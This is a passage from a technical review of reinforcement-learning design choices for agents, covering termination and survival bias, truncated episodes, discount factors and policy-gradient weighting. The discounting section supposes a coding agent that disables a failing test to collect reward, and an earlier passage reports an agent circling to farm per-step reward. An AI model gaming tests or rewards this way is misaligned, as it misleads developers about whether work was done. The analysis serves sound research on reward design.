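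Kostrikov and colleagues show the survival bias in an example with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the step back a reward of 0, since the expert never takes it, but gives each step from 1 to 2 about 0.30 and the step to the goal about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's detour returns 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's path.

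The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues set D to 0.5 at every step, so the agent received a constant positive reward and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it earned more reward the longer it stayed upright. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. They corrected the bias by letting the discriminator learn a reward for the absorbing state too, and the arm then quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

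*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tests the formulas on small grid worlds where episodes can end in more than one way. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends early only at the goal. In GoToDoor, it ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, it ends when the blue door opens, although the agent should open the red one first. In DistShift, it ends at the goal or in lava. The table gives success rates over three training runs.

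| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, log 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

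With positive rewards, episodes always ran to the time limit. In GoToDoor, negative rewards produced shorter episodes than neutral rewards did, but also fewer successes, as termination bias predicts. A constant negative reward, which again contains no information about the expert, was enough to solve Empty, but in GoToDoor it sent the agent to the nearest door, whatever its colour.

The learned absorbing-state reward did badly in GoToDoor because it gives every ending the same value, so opening the wrong door earns as much reward as opening the right one. The neutral formula can give positive or negative rewards, and Jena and colleagues prove that it removes both biases when the discriminator is perfect, which real discriminators are not. Kostrikov and colleagues had already examined the same formula and found that early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert, most of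 its rewards are negative and agents learn to end episodes quickly. The grid tasks all reward finishing, so that problem would not show up in them.

Even the implementation of an algorithm can affect whether an agent prefers to end an episode early. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduced two diagnostic tasks in which an agent can either move between two states for ten steps or leave early. The reward is +1 per step in the first task and −1 in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second, while a third did the reverse. A method that learned rewards from comparisons succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Its code compared segments of equal length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step did not change the comparisons. The agent's preference for stopping therefore depended on the reward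 network's initialization. Learned rewards for language models raise the same issue, which a later section covers.

Language models that write reward functions can repeat the old mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for grid tasks such as DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, endless forward steps would earn a discounted return of up to 2, twice the maximum reward for success.

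Wang and colleagues note that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes, whereas a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, though it may still change which path is best. When they gave the model the results of short trial runs and a list of common failures, average success on DoorKey-8×8 rose from 58.3% to 97.6%. Most of that rise may come from the list, because success still averaged 87.6% when the prompts kept the list but left out the automatic diagnosis of each run. With ten runs per condition, the remaining gap could be chance.

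### Termination and truncation

An episode can stop because the task is over (termination) or because a limit on time, turns or tokens cuts it off (truncation). Unlike a terminated episode, a truncated one may have plenty of reward left to earn, and the developer has to decide what value to give it.

The decision depends on why the limit exists. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a limit that belongs to the task from one that only makes training convenient. If the limit belongs to the task, an unfinished attempt really has failed, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. Otherwise two identical-looking states can have very different values. If the limit is a convenience, the training code should fill in the missing future with an estimate, a step called bootstrapping. The target for the value of a state is then

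- r, if the task ended
- r + γV(s′), if the episode continued or a time limit cut it off

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state at which the episode stopped.

Suppose the training code cuts off the coding agent just after it runs the tests. The target for running the tests is 0.8 if the code bootstraps with γ = 1, but 0 if it treats the cut-off as the end of the episode. If the code ends a quarter of such attempts this way, the average target falls to 0.6 and running the tests first no longer has an advantage, although nothing about testing has changed. If the deployed agent will face no such limit, this is a difference in objective, because training optimises performance on a shorter task than the one the developer cares about.

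Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the three cases on a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and training episodes last three steps. An agent that treats the time limit as an ordinary ending and cannot observe the remaining time always heads for the closest goal, even when it cannot arrive in time. An agent that observes the remaining time stays put when neither goal is in reach. With bootstrapping, the agent learns to head for the larger reward from anywhere, which is the right policy when there is no time limit.

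The effect was large on harder tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with bootstrapping on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another task, the agent pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes of 50 steps usually left time for one target, but the agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO in 1,000-step tests. By contrast, a Hopper agent that could observe its 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the episode had continued.

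A language-model agent can in principle count its past turns, since they are in its context. That is enough when the turn limit is fixed, but if the limit varies between tasks, the agent also needs to be told the limit. Bootstrapping is harder to carry over because it requires an estimate of V(s′), which PPO can get from its critic but GRPO cannot, since it has no critic.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a method for use with GRPO in which a separate model predicts whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. When the prediction is confident enough, the code stops the attempt to save computation and uses the predicted outcome as its reward. Wrong predictions produce incorrect rewards, so some configurations force a quarter of the attempts in each group to run to completion. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises caution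 about stopping agents early because a late action often decides their reward. It also describes how training for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model, avoided estimates by storing attempts that reached the limit and resuming them in a later training step.

### Attempts that hit a limit

Developers of language-model agents usually score a cut-off attempt as a failure, penalise it more than a failure, leave it out of the update, or let the agent continue with a shorter context. The first three in effect give a cut-off attempt different values x. If a share q of the attempts that test first run out of time before patching, testing first is worth 0.8(1 − q) + qx, compared with 0.6 for patching at once.

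| Treatment of a cut-off attempt | x | Patching at once is better when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | −1 | 11% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | −0.5 | 15% |
| Scored as a failure | 0 | 25% |
| Left out of the update, group mean 0.7 | 0.7 | never |
| Bootstrapped from the last state | 0.8 | never |

An episode that hits its length limit can be scored as a failure. This is accurate if the deployed agent will have the same limit, but a limit that is too tight can stop learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a GRPO run on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle with a cap of 256 tokens. Every answer hit the cap and failed, so all attempts in a group had the same reward and zero advantage. The problem was the cap rather than the reward function or the algorithm. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers hit it, and the average reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

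In agent tasks, cutting an episode off too early also reduces the credit given to early exploration. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested this by taking attempts that had succeeded within a ten-turn limit, cutting off a random share of them at turn 3, and recalculating the advantages. The advantage of the first 500 tokens fell as that share grew, even though those tokens had led to success in every original attempt.

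*DAPO* (2025) introduced overlong filtering, which leaves truncated answers out of the loss so that training does not punish sound reasoning merely for its length. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, adding it to plain GRPO raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30 to 36. A later step added a gradual length penalty, which raised the score from 38 to 41. An answer loses nothing up to 16,384 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 and 1 at the cap of 20,480. These are the clearest measurements of either method, but they come from problems that the model solves in a single answer.

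Vision agents use a multi-turn version. *Video-o3* (2026), following the earlier system Mini-o3, multiplies the advantage by 0 if an attempt exceeds its turn or context limit. The attempt's reward still counts in the group mean. If two of four attempts succeed and two exceed a limit, the successful ones get +1 each and the others get 0 instead of −1. Training still reinforces the successful attempts but doesn't penalize the overlong ones. *InSight-o3* (2025) credits Mini-o3's masking with encouraging multi-turn interaction and making the reasoning more adaptable and diverse. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted a similar mask because overlong attempts had made training unstable.

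Masking has a side effect that these reports do not measure. It gives an attempt that reaches the limit an advantage of 0, the same as if its reward had equalled the group mean. When the group mean is 0.7, reaching the limit is therefore worth as much as a reward of 0.7. If the test output shows that the bug is hard and a patch has only a 30% chance of working, the agent does better by rerunning the tests until the limit than by submitting the patch. This is survival bias again, and it grows as the agent improves because the group mean rises.

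Penalising unfinished attempts removes the incentive to run past a limit instead of finishing with a low score. In *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025), an agent that searches stored conversations receives −1 if it exceeds its turn limit without submitting an answer. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to attempts that exhaust their token budget, since a grader cannot judge them reliably. The penalty has to be lower than the worst score for finishing. RUBAS subtracts 0.6 from a completed attempt if its final response contains no reasoning, so one graded under 0.1 would score below an attempt that was cut off.

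*Long-MDR* (2026) penalizes its research agent for hitting the cap only if the attempt fails. A long search that finds the answer therefore incurs no penalty, so the agent can keep researching when it needs to.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an unfinished episode according to why it stopped. The coding agent gets 0 if it runs out of turns or total context, because it made a real attempt and a penalty would discourage exploration. It gets −1 if it issues a malformed command or if the token cap cuts off a single response. Liu and colleagues worry that if these errors also scored 0, a length penalty would favor breaking off early over working to the end and failing. If the penalty rose linearly to 0.2 at 100 turns, an agent that broke off after two turns would score −0.004, while one that used all 100 and failed would score −0.2. Scoring the errors −1 makes breaking off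 the worst option. The main run used no length penalty, so the −1 made little difference there.

An agent that learns to end its episodes may still fail the task. *RTPO* (2026) tracked an agent trained on airline customer-service tasks. Between training steps 10 and 50, the share of attempts that never reached an ending fell from 37.5% to 0, while the share that ended normally but failed rose from 46.9% to 59.4%. Success rose from 15.6% to 56.3% at step 40, then dropped to 40.6% by step 50. The percentages are multiples of 1/32, so each is based on few attempts, but the shift from unfinished attempts to quick, wrong ones fits termination bias.

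**Continuing after a summary.** When the context fills up, the agent can also summarise its work and continue. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes the summary itself and resumes with that summary and a few recent turns. Training assigns the whole trajectory's reward to every segment, including the summary. Writing a summary brings no immediate reward, so its value, like that of running the tests, comes only from the states that follow. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice for a large model, triggered whenever the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, and reports substantial gains from it.

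Summaries change where an episode ends, but they don't remove the limit, since developers still cap total turns or tokens. *ECHO* (2026) reports that summaries lead to more turns, longer responses and more generation time. A bad summary can also lose information the agent needs, and CompactionRL found that task success depends on summary quality.

### Episodes wider than one attempt

An episode can also extend beyond a single attempt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained agents on trials of up to three attempts at the same task. If an attempt fails, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The trial ends at the first success. In this method, called LaMer, the return for an action at step t of attempt n is

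G = (rewards from step t to the end of attempt n) + γ_traj · (return of attempt n + 1) + γ_traj² · (return of attempt n + 2) + …

The cross-episode discount factor γ_traj is 0.6 by default. Ordinary training corresponds to setting it to 0.

With the wider boundary, a failed attempt can be valuable if it helps a later one succeed. Suppose the coding agent has two attempts at a bug. It can guess at a patch each time, with a 0.6 chance of success, or spend the first attempt collecting diagnostic output, which fixes nothing but raises the second attempt's chance of success to 0.95. Guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × γ_traj, and investigating is worth 0.95γ_traj. With ordinary training, investigating is worth nothing. At the default γ_traj of 0.6, investigating is worth 0.57 and guessing 0.74. At 0.9, investigating is worth more, 0.86 against 0.82, so the choice of γ_traj changes the objective.

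Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). They compared LaMer with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that was their strongest single-attempt baseline and also LaMer's optimiser. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
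|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the single-attempt agent on the first attempt but much better by the third, as expected of an agent that uses early attempts to gather information. A γ_traj of 0.9 worked better than 0.6 on Minesweeper, which hides most of its board, while the intermediate value of 0.6 was best on the other two tasks. LaMer also varied its attempts more than the single-attempt agent, which had settled into a few fixed patterns.

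LaMer's training also carried over to two kinds of task that Jiang and colleagues left out of training in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time at cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for the single-attempt agent. At placing two objects, the success rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another. The comparison also changes two things at once, since LaMer passes reward between attempts and lets the agent read about earlier ones. What the agent reads affects how well it does. On Sokoban, an agent that saw only its past moves solved 34.8% of puzzles within three attempts, while one that saw only its reflections solved 56.4%.

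The wider boundary brings back the problem of positive rewards before the end. LaMer stops the trial at a success, which is safe if failed attempts get no reward. If a task gave partial credit, the agent could get 0.8 for a near miss and then 1 for a success. With the default discount of 0.6, the total would be 0.8 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, more than the 1 it would get for solving the task at the first attempt.

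## Discounting later rewards

LaMer's γ_traj sets how much a later attempt counts. The ordinary discount factor γ does the same for later steps within one attempt. In the single-step setting γ drops out, since there is no later reward to discount. In the multi-step bug example, patching at once still returns 0.6, but the reward for testing first arrives one step later, so its expected return is 0.8γ. Testing first wins only if

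0.8γ > 0.6, that is, γ > 0.75

At γ = 0.7, testing first is worth 0.56 and the best policy is to patch without testing, even though testing repairs more bugs.

Developers set γ below 1 either because they want the agent to finish sooner, which is a choice of objective, or because they want to make learning easier. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) points out that it is hard to estimate how an action affects rewards far in the future, and that discounting shortens the period the estimate has to cover. A common measure of that period is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

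### A preference that changes twice

Raising γ does not always move the agent steadily towards the best long-run policy. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) includes an example with two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left | Right | Preferred branch |
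|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | Left |

The right branch has the higher discounted return when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the reward of 50 is discounted too heavily to matter. Above it, the later loss nearly cancels the gain. Within the range, discounting shrinks the loss enough to make the branch look better. A coding agent could face the same choice if disabling a failing test earned a reward on the next turn and an equal penalty one turn later. A developer who raised γ from 0.2 to 0.5 to make such an agent more far-sighted would lead it to make the worse choice and disable the test.

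Samiei and colleagues also measured which γ trains best in small grid worlds. When an agent had to collect 40 items from two tight clusters, γ = 0.938 gave the highest total reward, and when the items were more scattered, 0.969 did. In a task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best effective horizon was 128 steps. Setting γ to 1 makes the training objective match the total reward, but it was not among the best settings in any of these tasks. Because the score was undiscounted, a lower γ helped by making learning easier.

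### Turns and tokens

The effect of a given γ depends on what counts as a step. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a reward 20 turns away keeps 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its weight. If those turns hold 10,000 tokens and the code discounts per token, the reward keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. At 500 tokens per turn, a per-token factor of about 0.99998 would match the per-turn discount.

Even that conversion works only if all turns have the same length. Per-token discounting also penalises long turns, so it can rank two plans differently from per-turn discounting. Suppose the agent writes 300 more tokens when it tests first. With γ = 0.999 per token, testing first is worth 0.8 × 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.59, which is less than patching at once. With γ = 0.999 per turn, testing first is worth 0.799, which is much more than patching at once. If the code also counts 3,000 tokens of test output as steps, testing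 first is worth more only when the per-token γ is above about 0.9999.

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for language-model agents, compares three definitions of an action. When each token is an action, successful training has tended to use a single final reward with γ = 1. When each response is an action, γ can discount rewards turn by turn. When the whole interaction is one action, as in the usual multi-turn use of GRPO, there are no later rewards to discount.

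### Discounting as a charge on length

Language model training usually sets γ = 1. This works because episodes have finite length, as Yang and colleagues note, so the sum of rewards cannot grow without limit. When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, setting γ = 1 also makes the expected return equal to the success rate. But a correct answer then earns the same return whether it takes 200 tokens or 2,000.

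A γ below 1 removes that indifference. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximation for a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of success and L the average number of steps in a successful attempt, then for γ close to 1

J ≈ p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

With γ = 0.99, each extra step reduces a successful attempt's reward by about 1%. Approximating the discount as a fixed penalty of 1 − γ per extra step gives an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum number of steps in an attempt. For ten turns at γ = 0.99, the error is below 0.004, but when each step is a token and attempts run to thousands of tokens, γ has to be much closer to 1 for the approximation to be useful.

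Discounting lowers the return only for attempts that succeed, whereas the per-turn penalty in the previous section also lowers it for failures. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of fixing a hard bug after 20 more turns. A penalty of 0.01 per turn makes continuing worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the agent should give up. With γ = 0.99 and no penalty, continuing is worth about 0.08, so the agent should go on. Discounting a reward that is never negative therefore creates no termination bias, but it also gives the agent no reason to stop quickly when success is impossible. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small per-step penalty as equivalent to discounting in this setting. The two are equivalent in that both put accuracy first and length second when the penalty or discounting is small enough, but they measure length differently unless every attempt succeeds.

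Ayoub and colleagues trained models on maths problems with GRPO and multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γᴷ, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They did not discount the reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes dropped required tags or cut zeros from the end of long numbers.

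| Model and test set | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 37% shorter in these comparisons, mostly with little change in accuracy. The procedure made this outcome more likely, because Ayoub and colleagues kept the value of γ that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy. In a separate sweep with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, smaller values of γ kept shortening answers but could also lower accuracy.

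Each of these problems takes a single answer. If the whole answer counts as one step, multiplying its score by γᴷ defines a new score, which can change the best answer even in single-step training. The rule that γ has no effect in single-step training holds only when the code counts steps for discounting the same way the problem defines them.

### Blackwell optimality and average reward

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Testing first is Blackwell optimal in the bug example because it is best for every γ above 0.75, and the left branch is Blackwell optimal in the two-branch example. For tasks with a right-or-wrong final reward and a maximum length, Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest success rate and, among policies with that success rate, the shortest successful attempts. Blackwell optimality is therefore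 a precise target for developers who want accuracy first and speed second.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. If patching at once worked 79% of the time instead of 60%, testing first would be better only for γ above 0.9875. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that is best for the discounted task is also Blackwell optimal. Checking that the desired policy is best at the chosen γ is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, the Blackwell-optimal action is best from γ = 0.5 upwards, but another action ties with it at γ = 0.75, and an algorithm could return that one instead. For a finite set of tasks and policies, a developer could in principle set γ above the largest threshold of any task. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues chose γ by trial, lowering it until training accuracy began to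 drop.

Average reward, which suits tasks that never end, removes γ and scores a policy by its long-run reward per step. Suppose the coding agent faces an endless queue of bugs. Patching at once earns 0.6 per turn, while testing first earns 0.8 every two turns, or 0.4 per turn. Patching at once is better here because each turn spent testing delays the next bug. It is also better at every γ, so it is the Blackwell-optimal policy for the queue. For one user with one bug, testing first remains the better policy, so whether the task is a single episode or an endless stream can matter more than the value of γ.

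### The missing weight in policy-gradient code

When γ is below 1, it appears twice in the gradient of the discounted return:

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇log π(aₜ∣sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The advantage A already discounts the rewards that come after step t. The outer γᵗ also gives later steps less weight, because their consequences lie further from the start of the episode. Standard code computes the discounted advantage but leaves out the outer γᵗ. This makes no difference in a one-step episode, where t is always 0 and so γᵗ = 1.

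A version of Nota and Thomas's two-step example shows what goes wrong. An agent runs the tests with probability p₁ and, if it has run them, picks the right patch with probability p₂. It earns 1 if it does both and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted return is p₁p₂ and the discounted return is γp₁p₂. The table shows how strongly each update pushes the two probabilities up.

| Update | Push on p₁ | Push on p₂ |
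|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | p₂ | p₁ |
| Gradient of the discounted return | γp₂ | γp₁ |
| Standard code | γp₂ | p₁ |

Standard code discounts the reward when it updates the decision to test, but not when it updates the choice of patch. The resulting update is not the exact gradient of either objective, or of any other function. If it were, the rate at which the slope in p₁ changes with p₂ would equal the rate at which the slope in p₂ changes with p₁, but these rates are γ and 1.

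In this example the mismatch is harmless, because both pushes still point towards the best policy. It can cause harm when the same parameters control several decisions, as in a neural network. Nota and Thomas construct a case with γ = 0 in which the agent must use the same probabilities in every state. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 loses 1. In the next, action 1 loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. The correct discounted gradient gives the later state no weight, so it favours action 1. Standard code weights both states fully, so the 2 earned by action 2 in the second state outweighs the 1 earned by action 1 in the first. Training therefore pushes the agent towards always choosing action 2, which is the worst policy with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas report that similar cases exist for γ of 0.99 or higher in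 long tasks.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight well-known algorithms, including PPO, and found that all of them omit the outer weight, though only one of the original papers mentions this. Omitting it is practical because, with γ = 0.99, the correct weight is below 0.7% at step 500, so an agent that used it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode.

Researchers have tried to identify an objective that the standard update does optimize. According to *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), Thomas showed in 2014 that one version of the update follows the gradient of average reward if the policy does not affect which states the agent visits. This assumption makes a problem single-step, so it does not hold for most agents. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) instead treats the standard update as a biased approximation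 to the undiscounted gradient, partly because few practitioners care about discounted return in tasks that end. On that view, the error comes from discounting the advantage and shrinks as γ increases.

The size of the problem depends on the policy as well as on γ. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the standard update still reaches the best return when the policy has separate parameters for every state. For more general policies, its error bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which some states look the same to the agent (aliased states) and leaving out the weight leads to a much worse result.

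The mismatch is absent in language models trained with γ = 1 but present in systems that discount by turn. The update rules for GEM, GTPO and Kevin, all described below, leave out the outer weight. Kevin uses γ = 0.4, so following the discounted objective exactly would give the fourth turn a weight of only 0.064. That would probably be worse, since the aim is a fast program by the last turn.

### Experiments with agents

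In GEM, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess the agent learns whether the number is higher or lower, so the best strategy is binary search. They found that lowering the discount factor γ reduced the number of turns towards the optimum, which they put at log₂(50), or about 5.6. In one sample game, the agent trained with γ = 0.9 halved the range at each guess and narrowed it to one number after five guesses. In another, the agent trained with γ = 0.999 repeated earlier guesses and used all ten tries without finishing.

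If the only reward is 1 for the correct guess, the choice of γ mostly affects the training updates rather than which policy is best. Within k guesses, any strategy can find the target for at most 2ᵏ − 1 of the possible numbers, and a balanced binary search reaches that bound until it runs out of numbers. It is therefore the best policy at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. However, the incentive to finish early is much weaker at the higher value. Winning on turn 6 instead of turn 10 is worth an extra 0.20 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.004 at γ = 0.999, which sampling noise can easily hide.

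Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO cannot provide this incentive, because it treats the whole interaction as one action and so fixes γ at 1. They note that other developers get efficient behaviour by tuning the turn limit instead. Their argument is correct when the final reward is unmodified, but Ayoub and colleagues created the incentive in GRPO by multiplying the final reward by γᴷ. An agent developer could do the same with the number of turns as the exponent. Ordinary GRPO still cannot give each turn its own discounted return.

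**GTPO.** *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve maths problems by writing and running code over at most three turns. Its method, GTPO, gives every turn its own discounted return. It also gives failed attempts partial credit when their code resembles that of successful ones.

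| Test set | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 70.57 | 72.78 | 72.47 | 72.15 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.21 | 17.50 | 21.25 | 20.21 |
| Average of the two | 45.39 | 45.14 | 46.86 | 46.18 |

Ding and colleagues recommend γ = 0.9, but its lead over 1.0 is only 0.7 points, and the results do not follow a smooth pattern. The comparison may also mix two changes, because the scores for γ = 1.0 are identical to those of an ablation run that had neither discounting nor partial credit. If they come from the same run, partial credit could explain the 0.7 points. In that ablation, adding discounting alone lowered the average from 46.18 to 45.29. The evidence that discounting helped GTPO is therefore weak. This is not surprising, because the attempts are so short that γ = 0.9 still leaves 81% of the final reward at the first turn.

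**Exploration.** The effect on behaviour is much clearer in longer tasks. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, trained agents that can try actions and record what they learn before committing themselves. They varied γ from 0.5 to 1.0 in a household simulator, an online shop and two environments where the agent operates a phone or a computer. The table gives the average number of steps per task.

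| Environment | γ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 12.4 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 22.5 | 31.8 | 43.9 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 10.1 | 15.4 | 17.9 | 19.8 | 27.6 | 38.7 |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 13.2 | 19.8 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 44.8 |
| OSWorld (computer) | 11.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 42.6 |

The number of steps roughly doubled in every environment when the discount factor γ rose from 0.9 to 1.0. Hua and colleagues chose 0.9 because lower values discouraged useful exploration, while values near 1 led agents to collect redundant information that interfered with their decisions.

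The sweep does not isolate ordinary discounting, because γ also appears in the exploration bonus. The bonus is the larger of two estimates: how useful the agent's current notes are for completing the task, and γ² times how useful they would be with the newly observed state added. At γ = 0.5, the new information has to make the notes more than four times as useful to raise the bonus. At γ = 0.9, an improvement of about 23% is enough, and at γ = 1, any improvement is enough. The published advantage formula compares the rewards of single steps and adds no further discount, so much of the change in behaviour may come from the bonus.

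*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Over several turns, the model writes a kernel and revises it using feedback on whether it works and how fast it runs. A working kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and a broken one scores 0. When each turn received only its own score (γ = 0), early kernels got no credit for leading to better ones. Giving every turn the best score in the sequence ignored what each turn had contributed.

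Baronio and colleagues therefore tested two ways of passing later scores back to earlier turns: a discounted sum, and the maximum of the discounted scores. Suppose three successive kernels score 0, 1 and 2. The turns would then receive these rewards:

| Rule | Turn 1 (broken) | Turn 2 (slow) | Turn 3 (fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.08 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
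| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 2.00 |

With the sum and γ = 0.8, the broken first kernel receives a larger reward than the fast final one because more scores come after it. A γ of 0.4 still gives the first turn some credit but keeps the rewards in a sensible order. Using the maximum instead of the sum avoids this problem at either value and matches the evaluation, which counts only the fastest kernel in each attempt.

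The sum with γ = 0.4 had a weaker first turn but improved most over eight turns of revision, possibly because it rewards every working kernel and so gives the model more to learn from. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. Baronio and colleagues trained the final model on four-turn attempts using the sum and γ = 0.4. Counting the best of 16 attempts per task, it averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 for a model trained only on single turns. Both models produced a working kernel for 82% of tasks, so the gain was in speed.

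### Why the recommended values differ

The recommendations differ mainly because γ has different effects in these systems. In the number game, the agent can finish early, and a lower γ rewards it for doing so. Kevin's training attempts have a fixed number of turns, so γ cannot reward finishing early and only sets how much credit a turn gets for later kernels. Because each working kernel also earns a score immediately, the model can learn a lot without credit from distant turns. An agent rewarded only at the end has no immediate scores to learn from, and with γ = 0.4, a turn ten steps before the reward would receive about 0.01% of it.

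The three recommendations of 0.9 also differ more than they appear to, because the tasks have different lengths. For a final reward, γ = 0.9 leaves the first turn with 81% of the reward in a three-turn maths attempt and 59% in a six-turn guessing game. In a household task of about 22 steps, it would leave about 11% if the training applied γ to the final reward in the usual way.

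## Rewards learned from single-turn preferences and used over many turns

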